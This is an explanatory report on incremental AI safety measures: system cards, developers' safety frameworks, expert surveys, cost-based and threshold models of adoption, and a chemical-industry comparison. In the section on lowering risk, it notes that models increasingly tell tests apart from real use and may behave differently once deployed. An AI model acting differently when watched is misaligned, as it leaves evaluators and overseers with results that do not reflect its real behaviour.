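# Incremental AI safety measures and how developers' safety norms change

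## What is an incremental safety measure, and what is a safety norm?

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An incremental measure is a safety step that one such company can take alone without a heavy burden, and that people can accept even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. A safety norm is a practice that developers expect of one another, and a company that breaches it faces consequences, whether or not a law requires the practice. People who propose incremental measures usually hope they will become norms.

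One example is publishing a system card on the day a model comes out. A system card, or model card, is the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In July 2023, seven companies promised such reports in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023).

Publishing a model card takes the developer little extra work, because the testing, which is the expensive part, has usually happened already. When Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a card in early 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had run its evaluations before release and that the card was "forthcoming". That July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 without a card. According to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for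 dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If both accounts are right, the companies only had to write up their findings. Someone still has to finish the document while a launch waits, and the results may embarrass the company, but this burden is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

A developer also doesn't need to wait for its rivals. A company that publishes a card alone still gives its customers and regulators useful information, and it loses at most a little secrecy and a few days. People can also want the card for different reasons. The White House text covers tests for dangerous capabilities, limits on appropriate use, and effects on fairness and bias. Someone who fears that a model will help a terrorist make a pathogen will read the dangerous-capability results, someone who finds that far-fetched may care a lot about bias, and a corporate buyer may only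 want to know where the model fails.

Halting the training of more capable models meets none of the criteria for an incremental measure. A company that stops alone gives up revenue and its place at the frontier, and if its rivals continue, someone else will build a comparable model anyway. The case for stopping also depends on the disputed belief that future models could do enormous harm.

Many measures are only partly incremental. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Every developer has a commercial reason to guard them, even if it isn't worried about catastrophe. But keeping out ordinary criminals costs much less than keeping out a foreign intelligence service, so weight security can be incremental when it is meant to stop the former and far from incremental when it is meant to stop the latter. "Incremental" here describes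 how much a measure costs and how acceptable it is, not whether it works.

### Frameworks, if-then commitments and evaluators

A system card describes one model. A safety framework is more general and sets out how a developer will judge whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what the developer will then do. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

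Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a few routes to severe harm, commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each, it describes a level of capability at which the danger would become serious and tests its models against that level, typically before release and sometimes during training. A model that reaches the level needs stronger protection, such as tighter security for the weights or better defences against misuse by customers. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards before release if a model reaches "High", the lower of its two levels, and while the model is still in development if it reaches "Critical".

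The documents differ most in how far they bind the company. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine give conditions for halting a release. Only eight give conditions for halting development, so on METR's reading the other four companies had not written down any circumstance in which they would stop building a model. A pause pledge is a promise to stop training or release when the required protections are missing. It is the part of a framework that could one day cost the company a lot of money.

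Most of these documents are based on the if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have protection Y in place or stop". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet those conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

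It is hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal experiment would give capable people without expertise a laboratory and the model, and see whether they made a weapon more often than a group without the model, but nobody can run it. Developers could set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, and as of 2024 they mostly relied on written questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on easy questions probably can't help someone make a weapon, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous, so some companies bring in the safeguards early as a buffer.

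If-then commitments are attractive because people with opposite expectations can agree to the same one. Those who think the dangerous capability is close expect real protections soon, while those who think it is decades away or will never come expect little more than some testing. An if-then commitment is therefore incremental when a company makes it, but it may not stay that way. If the capability arrives before the safeguards do, the company must delay under its commitment, and it then faces the same disadvantages as any other company that halts alone.

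A third-party evaluator is a public or private organisation outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety practices. Google told TIME that one of the outside testers of its models was the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body. An outsider has less reason than the developer to interpret the results favourably, though it normally depends on the developer for access. A company could sign the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) without using an outside evaluator. Under these commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed, a developer considers the results of external evaluations "as appropriate" and explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks.

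### Conduct, promises, expectations and law

People who disagree about safety measures often fail to distinguish between what a company does, what it has promised, what the industry expects of it, and what the law requires. These differed in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's conduct is the easy part. The company released the model, had still published no card by 9 April 2025, and published one later.

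It is less clear what Google had promised. It had signed both the White House and the Seoul texts, which are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that are not legally enforceable in themselves. Under the White House text, companies agree to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", but only for models more powerful than any already on the market, and with no deadline. Under the Seoul text, they also agree to report capabilities and limitations publicly, again with no deadline. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of violating its commitments. Google answered that it was fulfilling them. It has a case on the wording, because a late report still counts as a report, but a weaker one on the purpose, because a model card that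 appears weeks after launch can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in those weeks.

The expectation of a card on launch day comes more from developers' habit of publishing them than from either text. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called it customary for laboratories to publish cards showing how they evaluated a model for safety, and Futurism reported that he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's DeepSeek. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies that the White House announced in 2023 or the sixteen original signatories at Seoul. A company can therefore follow a practice without signing a commitment to it, and signing one does not guarantee compliance.

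The legal requirement came last, with SB 53, a Californian statute on frontier AI that has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. It requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A developer that deployed a frontier model and published the report weeks later would now break the law, however it interpreted its older promises.

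### Signs that a norm exists

A practice can be universal without being a norm. Developers announce benchmark scores with nearly every model because good scores help to sell it, and a company that left them out would puzzle people more than offend them. Wide uptake is therefore necessary for a norm, but it is fairly weak evidence of one. The evidence is stronger if developers keep up the practice when it disadvantages them, for example when test results are bad or a competitor is about to launch. There also has to be some penalty for breaking the norm, such as a fine, lost customers, staff departures or public criticism.

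By these tests, system cards in mid-2025 look like a real but soft norm. Uptake was wide, but persistence was patchier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's card was late, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had released its Deep Research model earlier that year and published the card weeks afterwards. Developers seem to have been more consistent about publishing a card eventually than about publishing it on release day.

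Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly called xAI's lack of reporting on Grok 4 "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major laboratories. Nolan records no penalty for xAI beyond such criticism, which a company can probably tolerate if it isn't easily embarrassed.

The way people defended the two companies is also evidence of a norm. Google insisted that it was keeping its commitments, and Hendrycks denied that xAI had skipped safety testing. Neither argued that a developer owes the public no such report, though someone who rejected the norm outright could have said that instead of claiming compliance.

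Counting model cards can mislead, though, because developers may keep publishing them while changing what they contain. xAI did publish a card for the later Grok 4.5, but wrote in it that the card's primary purpose was to detail the model's capabilities, "to inform where this model is most useful". A simple tally would count this card the same as one written mainly to tell outsiders about dangers.

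### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: White House voluntary commitments
- September 2023: first safety framework
- 21 May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit
- 2025: the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice
- 29 September 2025: adoption of California's SB 53
- 1 January 2026: entry into force of SB 53

### Lowering risk, and lowering it enough

Whether a given measure lowers risk at all is a different question from whether such measures together lower it enough. People can answer yes to one and no to the other, and much of the argument over incremental measures comes from confusing the two.

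System cards could lower risk because a developer that must publish its tests has a reason to run them properly, and because outsiders can spot what it missed. Testing does sometimes change what companies do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount in *International AI Safety Report* that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is evidence for testing more than for publication, since a company could run the same tests without publishing them.

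But Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. A card might therefore give reassuring results for a model that behaves differently once customers have it. A report published on launch day also comes too late to prevent any harm the model does inside the company before then.

Whether the measures are enough depends on how large the danger was to begin with. Suppose a set of measures cuts the chance of a catastrophe by a fifth. Someone who had put the chance at 10 per cent would now put it at 8 per cent and would probably still be alarmed. Someone who had put it at one in ten thousand may think the risk was already acceptable without the measures. They can agree completely about what the measures achieve and still disagree about whether to ask for more. This is also why incremental measures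 attract agreement so easily. A person only has to think that a measure helps somewhat to support it, and doesn't have to decide how large the remaining risk is.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave a split answer of this kind in its summer 2025 index of developers' safety practices. By Nolan's account, it credited the leading laboratories with some incremental progress but found that none of the major companies was adequately addressing the risks. The California Legislature was similarly guarded in *California SB 53* (2025), writing that it intended the statute to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on the developers.

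## Which measures do experts and developers agree on?

Nearly all the AI safety specialists surveyed think developers should test models for dangers before release, have outsiders test them too, and report accidents. Fewer think any given measure would work, and support often drops further when someone spells out what a company would have to give up. The most detailed figures come from a 2023 survey and a 2024 survey.

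### The 2023 survey of 50 practices

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts what AI companies should do, and 51 (55 per cent) responded. About half worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the rest came mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits. The survey ran in April and May 2023, a few months before any developer had published a safety framework. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

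Respondents rated 50 statements about what these companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For the average statement, 85 per cent agreed and fewer than 5 per cent disagreed. Seven statements won 98 per cent agreement, which in a group of 51 means everyone but one person. According to these, companies should:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it
- test it for dangerous capabilities
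- commission third-party audits of it
- hire outside "red teams" to attack it
- restrict how people can use it
- monitor its use after release
- review their own research for potential harms before publishing it

The least popular idea was that companies should notify one another before deploying a powerful model. It scored 0.4 and was the only practice without majority support, with about 42 per cent agreeing. The next lowest was that companies shouldn't release models much more capable than any that already exist (0.6), followed by letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before release (0.7), warning the people a model will harm (0.9) and notifying a government (0.9). Four of these five practices involve telling or showing something to outsiders before release. Third-party audits also involve outsiders but scored 1.8, and one difference is that a company commissions its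 own auditor.

Company employees were the most enthusiastic group, averaging 1.54 across all the statements, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of what the companies themselves support. Of the 33 respondents who let the researchers publish their names, eleven gave Google DeepMind as their employer, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. All of them answered as individuals, and Schuett and colleagues had looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, who can favour practices that their companies' executives would reject.

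The researchers also suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement. They didn't specify how or when a company should carry out each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI. They also didn't ask respondents for their reasons. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find practices worth working out in detail. That seems fair as long as nobody treats the 98 per cent as support for a particular policy.

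The 50 statements did not include whistleblower protection, which is now a standard item in lists of AI safety measures. They also did not mention system cards by name, though one statement covered publishing the results of risk assessments. Respondents proposed both measures when the researchers asked what was missing.

### Would the measures work?

It is easier to agree that a company should take a measure than that the measure will help. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts about effectiveness, and 76 answered. Those 76 included specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons and discrimination. They said whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical,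 biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The experts rated reporting safety incidents and sharing security information highest. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 per cent thought this would be effective, compared with 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessments before deployment and 62 to 87 per cent for third-party audits before deployment. The audits scored highest for weapons threats and lowest for damage to democracy, perhaps because an auditor can test whether a model gives useful advice about a pathogen but can't easily test how it will affect an election.

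Some technical measures had much less support. Half of the experts thought that "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, would reduce weapons threats, and fewer than half thought it would reduce each of the other risks. Registering large training runs in advance did not get majority support for any of the four risks. Support for advanced information security ranged from 36 per cent for bias to 66 per cent for weapons threats. This difference is to be expected, because strong security only helps when someone tries to steal a model, and a biased model can do harm without being stolen.

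At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, though a feasible measure may still be expensive or unacceptable to a company. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. A voluntary version could easily do less. Only 8 per cent of the sample, or six people, came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence of what developers think. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, but readers can check the published ratings to see which measures received less support.

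The assumption about regulators looks optimistic beside a 2026 survey of foreign-policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. The questions were about the world in 2035 rather than particular safety measures, so the results can't show whether experts have changed their minds about audits or incident reports since 2024.

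Polls of the public have the same wording problem. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 82 per cent said that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. But the pollsters asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and it is easy to agree with a safety precaution when the question doesn't mention any drawbacks.

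In an experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents in seven countries had to weigh trade-offs between hypothetical proposals, which differed in whether they favoured innovation or safety, public or private governance, and national or international authority. Respondents generally preferred safety over innovation and public governance over industry self-regulation. So the public may well support many incremental measures, but it doesn't seem content to leave them to the companies.

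### Lists of low-regret steps

Another way to find common ground is to look for steps that a person would be glad to have taken even if their view of AI turned out to be wrong. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, did this in a 2026 report with 23 recommendations. It was responding to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to "pace" the automation of AI research. In a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides. They therefore looked for measures that meet five criteria. A low-regret measure should:

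- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

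The third criterion is close to the idea behind an incremental measure, but it concerns the country's regret rather than the company's. Most of the recommendations are addressed to the US government. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's centre for evaluating AI. Others cover pandemic defences and technology for checking how other countries use their AI chips.

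Developers could act alone on only the first recommendation, which is to publish much more about how far they have automated their own research, including how often humans review the AI's work and how the models they use internally compare with the ones they sell. The Institute for Progress considers the commercial risk manageable because the leading companies probably know most of the general science already. A developer might reply that the proposed disclosures also include its training data and how it divides its computing power between tasks, which could help rivals. The institute would keep this disclosure voluntary and reserve legal mandates for information about risk management, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

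In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for steps that help, or at least do little harm, from many points of view. His eleven priorities include third-party testing, better protection for whistleblowers, "red lines" that trigger an emergency response, and stronger security at AI companies. He also wants preparation for an international slowdown, which is well beyond what one developer could do. He says he looked for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, so we can't tell from his list what people outside that group would accept.

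The two lists overlap on testing, whistleblowers and security, but they conflict over China. Todd would rather not take sides in a zero-sum competition, while seven of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations aim to extend America's lead over China, including through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger could regret those steps a great deal, so whether a step counts as low-regret depends on which outcomes the list's author has considered.

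### Seven measures that recur

Seven measures come up repeatedly in these surveys and lists. The levels of support in the table come from the surveys. The surveys don't include cost estimates, so the costs are rough judgements, as are many of the objections.

| Measure | What the developer does | Cost to the developer | Harm it should prevent | Who backs it | Who objects, or has reason to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
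| Risk assessment and capability tests | Looks for dangerous abilities and likely misuse before release | Staff and computing time, sometimes a delay | Release of a model that helps people build weapons or attack computer systems | 98% in Schuett and colleagues; 70–86% in Uuk and colleagues | Almost nobody in principle; some dislike repeating it for every update |
| Outside testing | Gives independent testers access before release | Staff time, exposure of secrets, possible delay | Dangers that the developer misses or plays down | 98% in Schuett and colleagues; 62–87% in Uuk and colleagues; Todd | Companies that fear leaks or lost time |
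| Safety framework | Sets danger levels in advance and says what it will do at each | Low until a model reaches a level, then possibly very high | Training or release without adequate protection | The twelve companies that METR compared | Critics who find the promises too weak; companies unwilling to promise a halt |
| Incident reporting | Reports accidents and near misses to authorities or other developers | Some staff time, embarrassment, legal exposure | The same accident happening again elsewhere | 70–91% in Uuk and colleagues; Institute for Progress | Companies worried about lawsuits |
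| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report dangers without retaliation | Little money, some risk of leaks | Managers hiding a danger | 66–75% in Uuk and colleagues; Todd; Institute for Progress | Companies protecting trade secrets |
| Publishing risk assessments | Releases the results or a summary | Some writing, embarrassment, hints to rivals | Customers and officials relying on a false picture | Respondents in Schuett and colleagues, with exceptions for secrets and hazardous details | Companies that consider the details proprietary |
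| Security for model weights | Protects the model from theft | Modest against ordinary criminals, very high against states | Theft by criminals or foreign governments | Todd; Institute for Progress | Companies and staff whose research strict security would slow down |

For several of these measures, the burden on a company depends on what it finds. A test takes some staff time, and if it turns up a serious danger, it can delay a launch. Reporting an incident takes an afternoon, but the report may later help someone sue. Participants raised the concern about lawsuits at a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held in May 2023. They also worried that competition law might obstruct cooperation between companies, and that a company might accept lower profits for safety only if its rivals did too.

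### Agreement on outside testing once the terms are specific

Experts in the 2023 survey supported risk assessments much less strongly when companies would have to do them more often or for more models. The statement that companies should assess a model's risks before deployment scored 1.9. The statement that they should treat a significant update like a new model, and in particular repeat the risk assessment, scored 1.1, and almost 14 per cent disagreed with it. A third statement, which extended the assessment to models that a company uses only internally, scored 1.0. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because treating an update like a new model may involve more than an assessment.

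Outside testing has more details to settle. The survey's statement was only that companies should commission third-party audits before deploying powerful models. A respondent who pictured a consultant trying out the finished chatbot for a week and one who pictured a public body with the right to stop the launch would both have agreed. The survey of companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), by contrast, has six questions on external testing before deployment.

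Testers with the least access use the model as an ordinary customer would. They can see whether its safeguards hold during the test, but not how dangerous it would be if someone got around them. To learn that, they need a version without the safeguards, and perhaps permission to train it further or inspect its internal workings. The developer exposes more secrets with each increase in access. Uuk and colleagues described audits in which testers have "appropriate access", so respondents didn't have to decide how much that was.

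They did ask separately about advanced access for vetted outside researchers, and 66 to 82 per cent thought it would be effective, about the same as for audits. So experts outside the industry still seem to agree on deep access. The evidence on developers is mixed. In the 2023 survey, giving independent researchers customer-style access to models already on the market scored only 1.2, well below audits, but company staff rated it higher than academics and civil society did. The groups were small, so that difference could be due to chance.

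Who does the testing also matters. Respondents were lukewarm about testing by staff from rival companies, who may understand the model best but have the most to gain from its secrets. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place its own staff inside the developers' companies. Some developers would find this much harder to accept than a contractor of their choice.

None of the 50 statements specified how long an audit should last. If testers get the final version three days before launch, they can report a problem, but the company will have little chance to fix it. If they start two months earlier, they test a model that may change before customers see it. A company that releases a new model every two months would spend about half of that time waiting if each finished version needed a four-week audit. A developer could support audits in principle and still consider that delay ruinous, especially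 if its rivals didn't have to wait.

The statement that companies should publish the results of outside scrutiny, or a summary of them, scored 1.4, compared with 1.8 for the audits themselves. It made an exception for proprietary information and for details that would create a significant risk. The exception is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else make one. But the statement didn't specify who decides what to withhold. If the company does, it can remove embarrassing findings along with hazardous ones. Todd suggests a third-party standards body that tests the latest models and publishes the results, which would take that decision away from the developer.

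An auditor who can only advise cannot block a release, so the final decision stays with the company. The 2023 survey had no statement about giving outsiders a veto. The closest statement was that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which still left the decision to the company. It scored 1.6 overall, with 1.4 among company staff and 1.9 among other respondents. The weaker measure of notifying a government before deployment averaged 0.5 among company staff and 1.5 among academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both are in the direction one would expect, because the company bears the burden.

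Uuk and colleagues asked about a measure closer to a veto, in which a third party sets red lines that trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts thought this would be effective, depending on the risk. The figure was lower than for audits for all four risks, by about 7 percentage points for critical sectors and 25 for bias. Most of the experts didn't work in the industry, though, and they were assuming a competent regulator.

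The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. The Institute for Progress wants more oversight but worries that regulators could misuse their powers. It wants CAISI to write guidelines with risk thresholds, but crossing one would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources away from the risky research.

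## Why would a developer adopt a measure, and when would its rivals follow?

Nearly every safety measure takes staff time or computing power, or delays a launch, so even a developer that wants to reduce risk has to choose which ones to adopt. One way to predict its choices is to treat safety as something it buys with a limited budget. Buck Shlegeris describes this idea and its limits in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*.

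### Choosing measures on a safety budget

In Shlegeris's model, a developer trades safety against usefulness. Usefulness can mean several things, including speed. For example, a measure might slow all the developer's work by 20 per cent. The safety budget is the amount of usefulness the developer will give up. A developer that uses this budget efficiently adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost, until the budget runs out.

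Suppose a developer will delay a launch by up to ten days for safety and can choose from four measures. The figures below are illustrative, the units of risk are arbitrary, and the measures' risk reductions can be added together.

| Invented measure | Cost (days of delay) | Risk reduction (units) | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: a second model checks what AI agents do inside the company | 4 | 8 | 2.0 |
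| Outside testing of the finished model | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Limits on which staff can copy the weights | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A stricter filter on offensive language | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The developer should choose monitoring and outside testing, which together use all ten days and cut the risk by 17 units. No other combination within the budget cuts it by as much.

Someone who wants more safety can then either improve the measures or increase the time the developer is willing to wait. If the testers learn to do the same work in four days instead of six, the developer has two days left for the limits on copying, and the total rises to 19. A developer willing to wait twelve days also gets 19, because it has time for all three measures without shortening any of them.

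Shlegeris thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. The first shares the safety advocate's beliefs and values but is in a hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is a year behind. It wants the most safety it can get for a given delay, so techniques that cause less delay help it directly. Oddly, anything that makes such a developer more capable should also make it devote more to safety, because extra speed matters less to a company that is already fast. Shlegeris expects this effect to be weaker than it sounds, since advances leak to rivals through products, hires and conversations.

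The second kind of developer cares less about the risk, but people who do care can put some pressure on it. The clearest case is a group of valuable employees who could quit. The company might agree to changes up to a certain total cost and let the employees choose them. They would ask for the measures that they think reduce risk most for that cost, and because they work there, they could check that the company had carried them out. If the developer shares the employees' values but doubts that the danger is real, evidence can also persuade it to accept a higher total cost.

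### When the developer has to satisfy someone else

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A company that wants to calm its staff will choose whatever calms them with the least effort, and the staff may not have thought hard about which measures work. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on that too. Legislators have to pick measures in advance, prefer ones an official can verify, and may accept amendments from company lobbyists.

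Suppose the developer in the example wants to satisfy journalists and politicians who are angry about a chatbot's insults, within the same ten days of delay. Based on how much each measure pleases these critics, the filter scores 8, outside testing 5, monitoring, which nobody outside the developer can see, 2, and the limits on copying 1. The best choice is then the filter and outside testing, with a total score of 13. The developer still accepts ten days of delay but cuts the risk by only 10 units instead of 17.

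Neither way of increasing safety works as well as before. If engineers cut the time monitoring takes from four days to two, a developer that uses its time efficiently can add the limits on copying and reach 19 units. The developer under pressure doesn't change its choice, because its critics still care more about the other measures. Giving it twelve days instead of ten lets it add the limits on copying, but its total only rises to 12 units. It then spends more days on safety than the efficient developer did at the start and gets less safety from them.

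The critics in this example may be reasonable, since insults do harm that the example doesn't count. The pressure may also be useful, because without it the developer might have done nothing, and 10 units is better than zero. But campaigners can't assume that a company that takes safety more seriously will adopt the measures they have in mind.

A law could in theory restore the efficient choice by capping the total risk and letting the developer decide how to stay under the cap. Shlegeris finds this implausible. He expects developers to impose a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent a year. Regulators who believed that would consider it insane and demand something much more drastic than a cap. If a company claimed to be under a legal limit, he would suspect its risk assessment. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller could be more hopeful about a cap, but would still need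 a way to measure the risk.

Shlegeris therefore suggests judging some measures by political feasibility, meaning how much effort it would take to get companies to adopt them. This depends partly on the burden on the company, but also on how easy the request is to explain, who happens to like it and whether anyone can check compliance. He also favours techniques that still work when a company isn't sincerely trying, and he has become less keen on relying on a few insiders to carry out measures that demand little of the company. His point about checking may help explain why system cards spread so early. A journalist can quickly check whether a company has published one, but not whether it monitors its own AI agents properly.

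### How one company's choice affects the next

How much a developer will give up for safety also depends on what its rivals do, since a four-week audit is much less of a handicap if they all wait too. Many developers may therefore be willing to adopt a measure once enough others have.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes situations like this. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will break a window whatever anyone else does, another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person has started, and so on up to 99. The first person sets off the second, those two set off the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

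The same reasoning applies to ten developers deciding whether to adopt a safety measure. The first adopts unconditionally, the second adopts once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, so all ten adopt. If the second developer instead waits for two others and the rest stay the same, the first still adopts, but nobody is willing to follow a single company, so adoption stops at one.

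Granovetter also gave the general rule. Let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group that has acted by time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second version of the example, one developer in ten has adopted, and only one in ten has a threshold that low, so nothing further happens.

The average threshold in the two groups of developers is almost the same, 4.5 in one and 4.6 in the other. Observers would probably read too much into the outcome, concluding that the industry cared about safety if they saw ten adopters and that it didn't if they saw only one. Granovetter thought the model was especially useful where most people favour an action but nobody takes it.

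A campaign's effect also depends heavily on which company it persuades. In the stalled group, lowering the threshold of each of the five most reluctant companies by one changes nothing. But if any one of the nine holdouts adopts for its own reasons, the companies with a threshold of 2 will follow, and eventually all ten adopt. A regulator that compelled one more company to adopt would have the same effect.

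In Granovetter's simplest version, nobody who has joined can leave, but developers can drop a measure they have adopted. Suppose all ten have adopted it, and each keeps it only while enough others do. If the first developer drops it permanently, the most reluctant one, which needs all nine others, sees only eight and drops it too. The next most reluctant follows, and so on until none remain. Even a measure that every developer has adopted can therefore collapse after one drops it.

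Real developers don't count all their rivals equally, and a small company may care much more about what OpenAI does than about what three other small companies do. The model also takes thresholds as given and doesn't explain where they come from. Several things could plausibly lower them:

- **Cost.** A developer loses little by publishing a report alone, so its threshold for that may be zero. Training is another matter. The essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* raises the question of whether AI researchers would adopt even a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI if it added 10 per cent to the computing power needed for training.
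- **Customers.** If large buyers insist on outside testing, a developer gains sales by adopting it early.
- **Staff.** Employees who might leave for a more careful rival make it expensive to lag behind.
- **Public scorecards.** A published ranking tells each company what the others do and embarrasses the ones at the bottom.
- **Expected law.** A company that expects a requirement next year gives up little by complying now, and it may hope that voluntary action will persuade legislators to hold back.

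These influences can also raise thresholds. A company whose customers want speed, or whose staff think a measure is pointless, may wait longer than its managers would like.

Another simplification in the model is that a company either adopts a measure or doesn't. In practice, it can adopt a measure on paper and change very little. The chemical industry is the best-studied example.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

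In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that Americans didn't distinguish much between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to join. Jennifer Nash, who compared the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that such codes emerged in industries that the public and government saw as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

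The programme had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left each company to decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, but nobody outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

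These details come from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which tested whether the programme worked. It might have worked because executives would be ashamed to lag behind their peers at meetings, new values would take hold inside companies, or members would teach one another cheap ways to cut pollution. But a company could also join for the reputation and do little. Membership might even have hidden careless companies by making them look the same as careful ones.

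American law requires factories that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals to report their emissions, so King and Lenox could compare the programme's members with non-members. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The programme had 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants because they were large.

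Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members. This is consistent with thresholds, since a company like DuPont suffers so much from the industry's bad reputation that it may gain by acting first, whatever the others do. But members were also dirtier than non-members in the same line of business, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly.

This doesn't show that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, though that estimate relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not sped up its members' progress. The industry's total emissions,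 weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have credited the programme with a large improvement, and that claim would have been hard to refute without a comparison group.

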